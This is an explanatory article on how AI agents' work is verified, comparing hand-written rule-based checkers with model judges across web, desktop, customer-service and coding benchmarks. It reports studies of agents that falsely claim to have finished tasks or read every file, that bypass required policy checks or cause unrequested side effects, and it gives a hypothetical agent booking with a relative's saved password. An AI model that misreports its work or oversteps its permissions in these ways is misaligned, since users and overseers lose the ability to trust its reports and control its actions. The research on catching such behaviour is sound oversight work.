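# Verifying what AI agents do in complex environments, and the limits of rule-based verifiers

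## What does it mean to verify what an AI agent did?

Verifying an AI agent means deciding, from evidence, whether it did its assigned task and whether it did so acceptably. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools or operating software, for example to click through websites, edit files, query databases or change code. Anyone can read a chatbot's answer on the page, but most of an agent's work consists of changes to software, so a person has to inspect the software to see what changed.

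Developers run agents through thousands of attempts, so they check them with a verifier, a procedure that takes a task and the evidence of an attempt and returns pass, fail or, in some designs, no decision. The usual verifier is a program that someone writes by hand for the task. Such rule-based verifiers are fast, repeatable and cheap to run, but they can reject good work done in a way the programmer did not foresee and accept bad work that happens to satisfy the rule. Researchers study how often this happens and whether verifiers built on language models do better.

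Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two at a particular restaurant at seven on Friday. The environment is the software the agent acts on: a browser, the booking site and the reservation database behind it. The agent reads the page, picks a time, types a name and clicks a button. The trajectory is the ordered record of the attempt, including the agent's observations, actions, tool calls and messages. When the agent stops, it leaves the environment in a final state, which includes records that no screen displays. If the attempt worked, the database contains a new reservation. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for verifier, "transcript" for trajectory and "outcome" for final state.

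### Result, conduct and side effects

A verifier can check whether the agent booked the table, how it did so, and whether it changed anything else or broke a constraint. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the site requires a login that the user never supplied, and the agent reports this and stops, it has done nothing wrong even though the user has no table. If the agent instead finds a relative's saved password in the browser and books with that, the user gets the table, but most users would object to the method. The agent could also book the right table in the proper way but accept a paid membership while doing so.

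*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for web tasks that judges process and outcome separately. The process score, between 0 and 1, is the share of available points the agent earned on a list of criteria. The outcome label is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A login wall or a fully booked evening doesn't lower the process score, but the outcome still counts as a failure. The verifier also checks the trajectory for side effects, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a task might go wrong. In one case, the agent was asked only to compare two shops' delivery terms for a coolant sensor, but it also put the part in a shopping cart. In another, the agent found the right page of transit maps and extracted the maps' names but never gave the user the list. A human annotator at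 first gave that attempt too much credit because the workflow looked right.

Even checking the result takes some judgment. If the user names one booking site and the agent books the same table through another, the task may or may not count as done. Rosset and colleagues assume that the user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the platform unless the request indicates otherwise. Another designer could fairly treat the named site as a requirement.

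Designers also have to decide how much an agent's steps should count. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. But a company that requires a certain procedure would probably not call an attempt successful if the agent violated it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They found procedural violations, such as bypassing a required policy check, in 27–78% of the attempts that the benchmark had counted as successes.

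### Where the evidence comes from

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate phones and computers, and distinguishes between the recorded trajectory, the current screen and the stored state. For the restaurant booking, the trajectory contains the click on "confirm", a fresh screenshot shows what the site displays now, and the stored state is the row in the reservation database.

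A recorded click shows that the agent tried to book, but the site may have dropped the request without a visible warning. A confirmation page is better evidence, though it can appear even when no booking was recorded. For that reason, WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, checks the site's backend to confirm that an order exists, as Anthropic notes. Sun and colleagues make the same point with a note-taking app, where text on the screen shows that the agent typed the note and reading the file shows whether the app saved it.

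Stored state also omits some of what an agent did. The reservation row looks the same whether or not the agent used a relative's password, and it doesn't include what the agent told the user, which only the trajectory records. Identifying what the agent changed also requires comparing the final state with the state before the attempt, so Sun and colleagues record an Android phone's application storage before each attempt in their tests. In one case, the task called for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two competing verifiers passed the attempt, but checking the phone's media store revealed the extra clips.

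The evidence a verifier can use usually depends on what it can access. On a test server that the developer controls, the verifier can query the database directly. It can't do that on a real restaurant's booking site, so it has to rely on the trajectory and the screen. These are sometimes inconclusive, and in live environments Sun and colleagues' verifier then abstains.

### The agent's report as a claim

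Most attempts end with a message from the agent, such as "Your table is booked." The message is part of the trajectory, but it was written by the agent whose work is being checked. Sun and colleagues therefore class it as asserted evidence, as opposed to attested evidence such as a file read or a database query. A verifier can use an assertion to decide what to inspect, but it needs other evidence to conclude that the agent met a requirement of the task.

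Advani measured how often such messages are false by comparing agents' closing messages with database state in 9,876 simulated customer-service attempts by eight families of models. Of these attempts, 1,730 failed. The agent still claimed to have completed the action in 45% of the failures on airline tasks, 47% on retail tasks and 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state independently, which may explain the lower figure, but one such domain is not enough to prove it. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, a rough method, but human readers agreed with the classification on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

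Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents read the files they were supposed to review. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with files that fitted within each model's context window. They then checked the tool calls, using a lenient standard that counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of full coverage and another 27.5% with no mention of the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The test compares the agent's report with the record of its run, so it does not require a judgement about intent.

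*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how agents report progress during a task, concludes that such reports are useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the sole authority where trusted software events can establish the same fact. Checking the facts can also fail. Sun and colleagues' verifier could inspect the machine after each attempt, but it still accepted about one in five false completion reports.

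### What people use verdicts for

The most visible use of a verifier's verdicts is the benchmark score, usually the share of tasks on which the verifier passed the agent. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely even if the verdict was wrong. Developers also use verdicts to choose training data, keeping only the trajectories that pass. Rosset and colleagues warn that wrong verdicts compound and corrupt both benchmarks and training data. In *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for verifiers, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the growth of reinforcement learning makes the problem pressing, because developers need verdicts at scale in environments for which nobody has yet written checks.

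Verdicts also determine when an agent in everyday use may stop. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the user can set a condition such as "all tests in this folder pass". After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". This model doesn't run commands or open files, so the working agent's own output must be able to show that the condition is met. In a related service, described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a separate grader scores the finished product against a rubric, a list of criteria that the user supplies. If the product falls short, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain in *Outcomes*, a guide to the service, that it is needed because agents are "good at producing things that look done".

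### How to count a verifier's mistakes

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as true. These labels come from human annotators or a benchmark's checker. Suppose an agent tries to book a table 100 times and succeeds 40 times. The verifier passes 30 of the attempts, 27 of which succeeded.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
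|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Truly unsuccessful | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 13 successful attempts that the verifier fails are false rejections, or false negatives. The 3 unsuccessful attempts that it passes are false acceptances, or false positives. "False rejection" and "false acceptance" are less ambiguous, because software testers are trying to detect faults and so often use "false negative" and "false positive" the other way round. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), for example, uses "false negative" for a failed test that someone mistakenly reports as passed.

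Three rates follow from the table:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of successful attempts that the verifier passes: 27 of 40, or 67.5%.
- The true negative rate is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it fails: 57 of 60, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of its passes that are right: 27 of 30, or 90%.

Precision depends on the agent as well as on the verifier. Suppose the same verifier, with the same recall and true negative rate, checks 1,000 attempts by a weaker agent that succeeds only 100 times. It passes about 68 successes and 45 failures, so precision falls to 60%. If the passed attempts were used as training data, about two in five examples would be failures. Precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor estimate of precision on an agent with a different success rate.

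A benchmark score can also hide errors. Here the verifier reports a success rate of 30% when the true rate is 40%. If it had made 13 false acceptances instead of 3, it would have reported exactly 40%, even though 26 of its 100 verdicts would have been wrong.

The verifier in the table agrees with the reference labels on 84 of 100 attempts, but a verifier that failed every attempt would agree on 60. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the verifier passed 30% of attempts at random, it would agree with the labels on a pass 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the time and on a fail 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the time, or 54% in all. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.84 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.65. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the verifier that fails everything gets 0.

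People do not agree perfectly on these judgments either, so a kappa of 0.65 is not necessarily poor. When Rosset and colleagues had pairs of annotators independently judge 106 web tasks, the annotators disagreed about the outcome of roughly a fifth, for a kappa of 0.57. Kappa was only 0.45 on whether the agent had carried out the task well.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty long before there were AI agents. They test a program by running it on some input and comparing the output with the correct output, which assumes that somebody knows the correct output. The procedure that makes this comparison is called a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to work by William Howden in 1978. Howden wrote in 1981, in a passage reproduced by the software-testing site DevelopSense, that an oracle could be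 anything from a table of hand-calculated values to an informal description of the design. An oracle is easy to find for a program that adds numbers, but *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) notes that compilers, simulators and search engines may have no usable one. Barr and colleagues measure real oracles against an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general an oracle cannot be both, and the verifier in the table above is neither. Even the ideal is debatable, since *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground truth for a software system when one engineer or user may expect different behaviour from another. Barr and colleagues conclude that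 where no automatic oracle is adequate, the last source of an answer is a person, who may know of expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

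## How do rule-based verifiers work, and what do they do well?

A rule-based verifier fetches evidence from the agent's attempt, such as an answer, a file or a database row, and compares it with something its author wrote down before the attempt began. The main families differ in the evidence they fetch: text and web pages, the state of a whole machine, a database, or the results of a test suite.

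### Matching an answer, an address or a page element

*WebArena* (2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of ordinary websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. The developers run these copies themselves, so they can reset every site to the same starting state and inspect it afterwards.

When a task asks a question, the verifier compares the agent's answer with an expected one. If the task is to name the customer with the most cancelled orders, the function exact_match gives a score of one only if the answer is identical to "Samantha Jones". If the task is to find a customer's name and email address from a phone number, a looser function, must_include, checks that the answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" and ignores the other words. A few requests are impossible, such as finding a contact number that the shop doesn't publish, so the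 expected answer is "N/A".

Other tasks ask the agent to reach a page or change something. The task's author writes a locator for these, a short piece of code that retrieves the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's API or a search for an element on a page. For example, one task is to ask on the forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The locator finds the latest post, and the checker tests whether the post's URL contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". For a task that ends on a particular page, the checker compares the browser's final URL with the expected one. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of more tedious web tasks, kept these checks of text, URLs and page elements.

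WebArena also uses a model to check some answers. A walking time of "2h58min" could also appear as "2:58" or "2 hour 58 minutes", so for answers like this a third function, fuzzy_match, uses GPT-4 to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on websites rebuilt in the styles of different years, handles much more of this variation with rules. Its checkers put answers into a standard form before comparing them. They remove accents and formatting, convert "thirteen" to 13, and don't count the "10" in "100" as a match. Rules like these score 229 of the 231 goals, and a model judges the two that need a subjective comparison.

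The rules agreed with a model judge on 99.87% of the attempts by the agent that supplied TimeWarp's training data. But the judge passed about 98.6% of those attempts, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with it almost as often. A separate test is more informative about wrong answers because it required each checker to reject three realistic near misses and the correct answers to other goals.

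A checker can also read the browser's traffic. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), WebArena Verified, a revised version of the WebArena benchmark, validates some tasks by looking for a specific request from the browser. An agent that gets the same result through the site's programming interface never sends that request, so the paper compares browser agents with agents that use the programming interface by checking the answer or the resulting state of the website.

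### Reading the final state of a machine

*OSWorld* (2024) applies the same idea to a whole desktop computer. Its 369 main tasks run on Ubuntu Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the developers can save and restore. Each attempt starts from a saved state with the necessary files and windows open. When the agent stops, the system completes any steps the check needs, such as saving a file. A "getter" function then extracts the evidence, and an "evaluator" function scores it.

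For most office tasks, the evaluator compares the finished document with a reference file or inspects one property, such as the page style. Other tasks are harder to check. To find out whether the agent deleted Amazon's cookies, the getter reads Chrome's cookie data. To check an email account, it decrypts the settings stored by the mail program Thunderbird. For the code editor VS Code, the developers wrote an extension that exposes its internal settings. If the right answer changes over time, as with the number of citations to a researcher's paper, the getter looks up the current value at scoring time.

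Writing such varied checks takes a lot of work. The benchmark has 134 different evaluation functions, and writing and examining the check for one task took about two hours on average.

A single pass or fail also becomes less informative as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. A binary score would give zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only the final step. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore scores the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, which the agent can satisfy in any order. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. Model judges assess questions such as whether an edited image looks as requested, but they account for only 11.53% of the total score.

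### Comparing a database with its expected contents

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, the agent works for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent reads and changes a database through tools and has to follow a written policy. The conversation can go differently every time, so the checker compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, rather than comparing the conversation with a script. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed.

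In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Mei will choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should record the return. In pseudocode, the checker looks like this:

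```
function check(initial_db, final_db, agent_messages):

    expected_db = copy of initial_db
    in expected_db, record a return:
        order    #W2890441
        item     2366567022            (the water bottle)
        refund   credit_card_1061405

    r_action = 1 if final_db equals expected_db, else 0

    r_output = 1 if "54.04" and "41.64" both appear
                 in agent_messages, else 0

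    return r_action × r_output
```

Suppose an agent looks up the order, tells Mei both amounts and records the return when she agrees. The final database matches the expected one, so r_action is 1. Both amounts appear in the messages, so r_output is 1. Their product is 1, so the attempt passes.

If another agent records the same return but tells Mei only about the $54.04, the database is still correct and r_action is 1, but r_output is 0 because "41.64" is missing. The product is 0, so the attempt fails. An agent that told Mei both amounts but then recorded the exchange would also fail, because r_action would be 0.

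This method works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, two good attempts could send the refund to different cards. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent and checked every task with a low success rate for ambiguity. They describe this as accepting slow annotation in return for fast scoring. They also acknowledge that an agent can pass despite breaking the policy, for example by recording the return before Mei confirms it.

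The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps the database comparison and adds other checks that a task can use. One tests a condition in the final state, such as whether a customer's phone service is connected. Another tests whether the trajectory includes required actions. A third tests whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of a problem.

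### Running a repository's tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) checks coding agents with tests that programmers had already written for their own software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer later resolved with a change that also updated the project's tests. The agent receives the issue and the old code but not the new tests.

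Jimenez and colleagues chose tests by running them before and after applying the developer's solution. Tests that go from failing to passing show whether a change resolves the issue, and tests that pass both times show whether existing features still work. The average task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, and the median task has 51 additional tests that check existing behaviour.

To score an attempt, a script restores the old code, installs it, adds the tests, applies the agent's change and runs the tests. All the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. If the change doesn't apply cleanly, the script tries once to repair its formatting and gives the attempt a zero if that fails.

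The tests run the code instead of comparing it with the developer's solution, so an agent can fix a bug in its own way. But if a test calls a function that the developer created for the solution, a working fix can fail because the agent couldn't guess the function's name. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks where they detected this problem.

The same rule applies in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer descriptions and more reliable tests (*Kozuchi Agent*, 2026). OpenAI introduced the subset in August 2024, but by February 2026 it had stated publicly that the subset no longer measured frontier coding ability (cited in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026).

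### The advantages of a fixed program

A fixed program normally gives the same input the same score, while a model judge may not. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI gave their model judge three identical copies of one piece of work. The judge scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. A program's consistency makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent, because a change in the score can't come from random variation in the verifier. The score can still be wrong, since a faulty program repeats its mistake on every run. A program that looks up live information, as some of OSWorld's do, can also change its verdict when that information changes.

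Rule-based verifiers take little compute to run because comparing strings or querying a database doesn't require a call to a model. Most of the effort goes into writing them. Two hours of work on an OSWorld check comes to less than a second per attempt if developers use it for 10,000 training attempts. Spending that long on a check would make little sense for a request that one user makes once.

An agent also can't pass a program's check just by sounding convincing. If it tells Mei that the return is complete but hasn't recorded it, the database comparison still fails. A model judge reads that message as part of the evidence and might pass the agent because of it. An agent can still exploit a gap in a program's rules, but only by producing something that satisfies them.

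Rule-based verifiers can read cookies, spreadsheet formulas and stored settings that screenshots don't show. This seems to work especially well with structured business records. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed. It found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in the business software ServiceNow, but found some in each of the other four benchmarks. However, a verifier with a 10% error rate would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors in a sample of 24. The audit also covered only failures, so it can't show whether WorkArena passes bad work.

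### OpenComputer

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for rule-based verifiers. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office software, the 3D modelling program Blender and the music editor MuseScore. A coding agent writes a verifier for each application before the system builds tasks for that application.

The coding agent first lists the kinds of state the application keeps and finds a reliable way to read each one. Browsers have a debugging interface. LibreOffice has an interface called UNO that lets other programs inspect an open document. Some applications keep their settings or history in SQLite, a database stored in an ordinary file, and some answer queries over D-Bus, a Linux system for passing messages between programs. The verifier can also read saved files directly or use the accessibility information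 that applications provide for screen readers.

The coding agent then writes endpoints, small commands that each return a structured answer about some part of this state. Each application has an average of 17.7 endpoints. The agent tests them on the running application with correct and incorrect results, missing files and inactive programs. If an endpoint fails, the agent debugs it and tries again.

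Each task has an average of 6.9 checks. In one task, the agent has to create a collection called Papers in the reference manager Zotero, with Vision inside it and Object Detection inside Vision. Three checks test whether the collections exist, and two test whether they are nested correctly. The reward is the share of checks that pass, so an agent that created all three collections side by side would get credit for three of these five checks. A task counts as completed only if every check passes. GPT-5.4, the best agent in the paper, completed 68.3% of the benchmark's tasks and had an average reward of 88.4%.

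#### Repairing the checkers

Tests written in advance can share the programmer's wrong assumptions, so Wei and colleagues also try the verifiers on real attempts. For each application, an agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks and the system saves the results. A language model judges each attempt against every criterion, while the verifier checks the same final state. If they disagree and the verifier seems to be at fault, the system revises it and runs it again on the saved state. The system may change the verifier's code and documentation, but not the task, the attempt or the expected result.

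One task in the photo manager darktable was to import three images, tag them and assign star ratings. The program marked six of the ten criteria as met, and the model marked all ten as met. All four disagreements concerned the tag. The program queried one database file for tag names, but the current version of darktable keeps them in another. The query produced an error, which the program counted as a failure by the agent. After the system corrected the query, the program marked all ten criteria as met.

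Wei and colleagues tested this loop on 450 simple tasks. The program and the model gave different results for at least one criterion in 159 of them, and the program was wrong in 76. The loop fixed 68 of these within three rounds, 47 of them in the first. The loop can't find a mistake that the program and the model both make, because it only checks criteria where their results differ.

#### Programs against a model judge

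To compare the two kinds of verifier, Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 completed attempts, then scored the same attempts with the repaired programs and with a model judge, using the same checklist for both. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots.

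The programs matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the model judge matched it on 95. On individual criteria, the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. This difference of about five points matters more when a task has several criteria. With 6.9 criteria per task and independent errors, a verifier would get every criterion right on about 83% of tasks at the higher rate and 57% at the lower one. Both verifiers did better than this on whole tasks, probably because errors cluster in the same tasks and because one more error often doesn't change the verdict on an attempt that has already failed.

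The judge's mistakes show why access to stored state helps. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into adjacent cells but put both words into the first. The result looked almost right in a screenshot, but a program could read what each cell contained. In terminal tasks, the important error message had sometimes scrolled out of view.

Much of the programs' advantage came from the repair loop. Before repair, the programs agreed with people on 85.2% of the same set of attempts, compared with 79.2% for the model judge. Repair raised the programs' agreement to 94.1%, so about nine points of their final 15-point lead came from a process that used a model's verdicts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for programs that a model has helped to debug than for programs on their own.

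The programs could also open files and query databases, while the judge had only screenshots and the record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Some of the gap may reflect the programs' better evidence rather than a weakness in the model's judgment.

The choice of tasks favoured the programs too. The task generator proposes goals without looking at the available endpoints, which helps keep them realistic, but the system retains a task only if a program can check its outcome. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because at least one criterion needed visual judgment. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to determine whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. Seventeen is a small number beside 1,000, but the generator also prioritises workflows that can be verified reliably when it fills gaps in the benchmark. The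 tasks often specify exact file paths, names and values. Many of the requests people make are vaguer, and these results don't show that programs would verify those as well.

*PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses apps designed so that a program can check what the agent did. Commercial phone apps rarely let an outside program inspect their data, so the researchers made 34 imitations in which the screen and the verifier use the same database. They create each task together with its checker, and every condition for success has to be visible in the agent's answer or the stored data. A program can therefore score thousands of tasks, but the imitations are less realistic than the original apps. An audit of four of the apps weighted each page by how often people visited it in the original. By this measure, the imitations reproduced the appearance of 97.7% of page visits but the working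 functions of only 73.0%.

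## How often do rule-based verifiers reject correct work?

OpenComputer and PhoneWorld choose tasks that a program can check, but rules do worse on many established benchmarks. On five web benchmarks, the official rules rejected 44% of the attempts that experts judged successful.

### Expert labels for 1,302 web attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic verdicts with human ones on 1,302 trajectories from 351 tasks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of everyday websites, and some of their tasks depend on images. WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++, contain office tasks in ServiceNow, and AssistantBench contains questions that agents answer by searching the open web.

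Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on a label. A second annotator labelled GPT-4o's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

The main results cover 1,106 of the trajectories. The published percentages imply that the experts counted 295 successes, while the rules passed 197 attempts, 165 of them correctly. The rules' precision was therefore 165 of 197, or 83.8%, and their recall was 165 of 295, or 55.9%. Dividing recall by precision shows how far the rules understate the success rate, because the number of correct passes cancels out:

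reported successes / true successes = recall / precision = 0.559 / 0.838 ≈ 0.67

The success rate according to the rules was 17.8%, about two thirds of the true rate of 26.7%. The 32 false acceptances narrowed this gap by offsetting some of the 130 false rejections.

A typical false rejection involves the wording of an answer. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. If it replies that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park, the checker rejects this correct answer because it accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

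The rules underestimated some agents more than others, so multiplying every score by 1.5 wouldn't correct the problem. Qwen2.5-VL's success rate under the rules was 87% of the rate experts gave it, while GPT-4o's was only 52% of its expert rate. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL according to the experts (42.3% to 33.3%) but lower according to the rules (25.6% to 29.5%). The order also flipped on WorkArena++, so someone using the official scores to choose between these two models would have picked the one that experts rated lower.

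Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges. The judges recognised more of the successes than the rules did, with recall between 71.5% and 89.8%, but none had a precision above 70%. A developer who selected training data with the rules instead of a judge would have thrown away more good examples, but a smaller share of the examples kept would have been bad.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these agents and judges. The comparison with model judges is probably the most outdated. Even with the same rules, the error rate can change as models improve, because a newer agent may phrase its answers differently or find other ways to do a task. The WebArena results apply to its original checkers, which other researchers have since repaired.

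### How many fail verdicts are wrong?

A developer looking at a list of failures needs to know how many of them are real. In the data from Lù and colleagues, the rules marked 909 attempts as failures, and experts judged 130 of those (14%) to be successes. That share is much lower than 44% only because most of these agents' attempts really did fail.

As agents improve, a larger share of a checker's fail verdicts are wrong, so a checker that was good enough for weak agents can become a poor guide to what strong agents can't do. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of good work and all bad work. If an agent succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks, the checker wrongly fails 2 attempts and rightly fails 80, so about 2% of its fail verdicts are wrong. If a better agent succeeds on 90 tasks, the checker wrongly fails 9 and rightly fails 10, so almost half of its fail verdicts are wrong.

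Dong and colleagues audited 150 trajectories recorded as failures, 93 from the collection described above and 57 from a revised release of OSWorld. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every trajectory. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 cases on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' answers. For the remaining 46, the researchers accepted the models' shared verdict.

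The audit found that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task and the checker rejected its work. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that had stopped working and CAPTCHA pages, which block automated visitors. These failures lower the agent's score but don't measure its ability. In another 5 cases, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the verdict was correct.

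The table compares the false rejections in the two studies. The counts for the first study again follow from its published percentages.

| Benchmark | Successes that the rules passed (Lù and colleagues) | Fail verdicts that were false rejections (Lù and colleagues) | Fail verdicts that were false rejections (Dong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 64 of 119 (53.8%) | 55 of 229 (24.0%) | 5 of 23 (21.7%) |
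| VisualWebArena | 46 of 79 (58.2%) | 33 of 222 (14.9%) | 3 of 23 (13.0%) |
| OSWorld | not tested | not tested | 8 of 57 (14.0%) |
| WorkArena | 34 of 37 (91.9%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | 0 of 24 |
| WorkArena++ | 20 of 52 (38.5%) | 32 of 324 (9.9%) | not tested |
| AssistantBench | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 7 of 104 (6.7%) | 0 of 23 |

The figures in the last two columns are close for WebArena and VisualWebArena. Because the audit took its web trajectories from the first study, this suggests that different reviewers labelled similar attempts similarly, but it isn't independent evidence about how the rules treat other agents.

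#### Why the checkers differ

All five false rejections on WebArena came from text matching. In one case, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five such posts, but the checker still rejected its answer.

OSWorld's checkers mostly inspect the final state of the machine, so the wording of the agent's reply usually doesn't matter. But several final states can satisfy the same request. If a user wants the total of a spreadsheet column, one agent might enter a formula and another might type the number. A checker that looks for the formula would fail the second agent, even if the user would have accepted either. Dong and colleagues attribute the eight false rejections on OSWorld to valid alternatives of this kind.

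WorkArena's forms restrict what an agent can enter, and the task usually specifies the values, so an agent probably has fewer ways to produce a correct result that the task author didn't expect.

WorkArena++ complicates this explanation. It uses the same software, yet its rules passed only 20 of the 52 attempts that experts considered successful. Its tasks combine several smaller ones, and a mismatch in any part may fail the whole attempt. Experts who worked mainly from screenshots may also have missed errors that the checker found in the records. Either way, structured records don't guarantee that a checker will accept good work.

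The audit's samples are too small to rank the benchmarks with confidence, so it can't establish that WebArena's checkers are worse than OSWorld's. The overall figure of 15.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The same method gives intervals for false rejections of roughly 10% to 42% on WebArena, 7% to 25% on OSWorld and 0% to 14% on WorkArena. The audit also can't measure false acceptances, because it covered only runs the checkers had marked as failures.

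### Experts disagree about success

Both studies treat human judgment as the standard, but people judge differently, so the estimated share of wrong fail verdicts depends on who reviews them. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 trajectories. The share of fail verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The trajectories included every case on which the models had disagreed, so they were harder to judge than a random sample.

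The number of false rejections found also depends on whether the reviewers have screenshots. When the researchers provided only the text of each trajectory, GPT-5.5 found 8 false rejections instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit that relies on text logs could therefore miss many false rejections.

Experts can also be too generous. Rosset and colleagues asked an expert to re-examine 30 attempts that the annotators for Lù and colleagues had marked as successful, and the expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the listing whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer. It opened a mattress listing whose picture was a screenshot from a phone, and the original annotator marked the attempt as successful.

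If the experts labelled some failures as successes, the rules' true recall could be higher than 56%, because the rules would have been right to reject those attempts. Suppose 8 in 30 of the 295 labelled successes were mislabelled, and the rules rejected all of them. About 216 true successes would remain, and recall would rise to 76%. Even under this assumption, which is the most favourable to the rules, they would reject about a quarter of correct work. If mislabelling were equally common among the attempts the rules passed and those they rejected, recall would stay at 56%.

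### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks avoid the problem of wording by running the agent's code, but a test can still require something the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure how often this happens in SWE-bench. In it, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three rating each one. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions.

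One flagged task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, the agent's code had to show a warning that the setting was being phased out, and the warning had to match a particular text. The scikit-learn developers had chosen that text in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so even a skilled programmer would have had almost no chance of passing.

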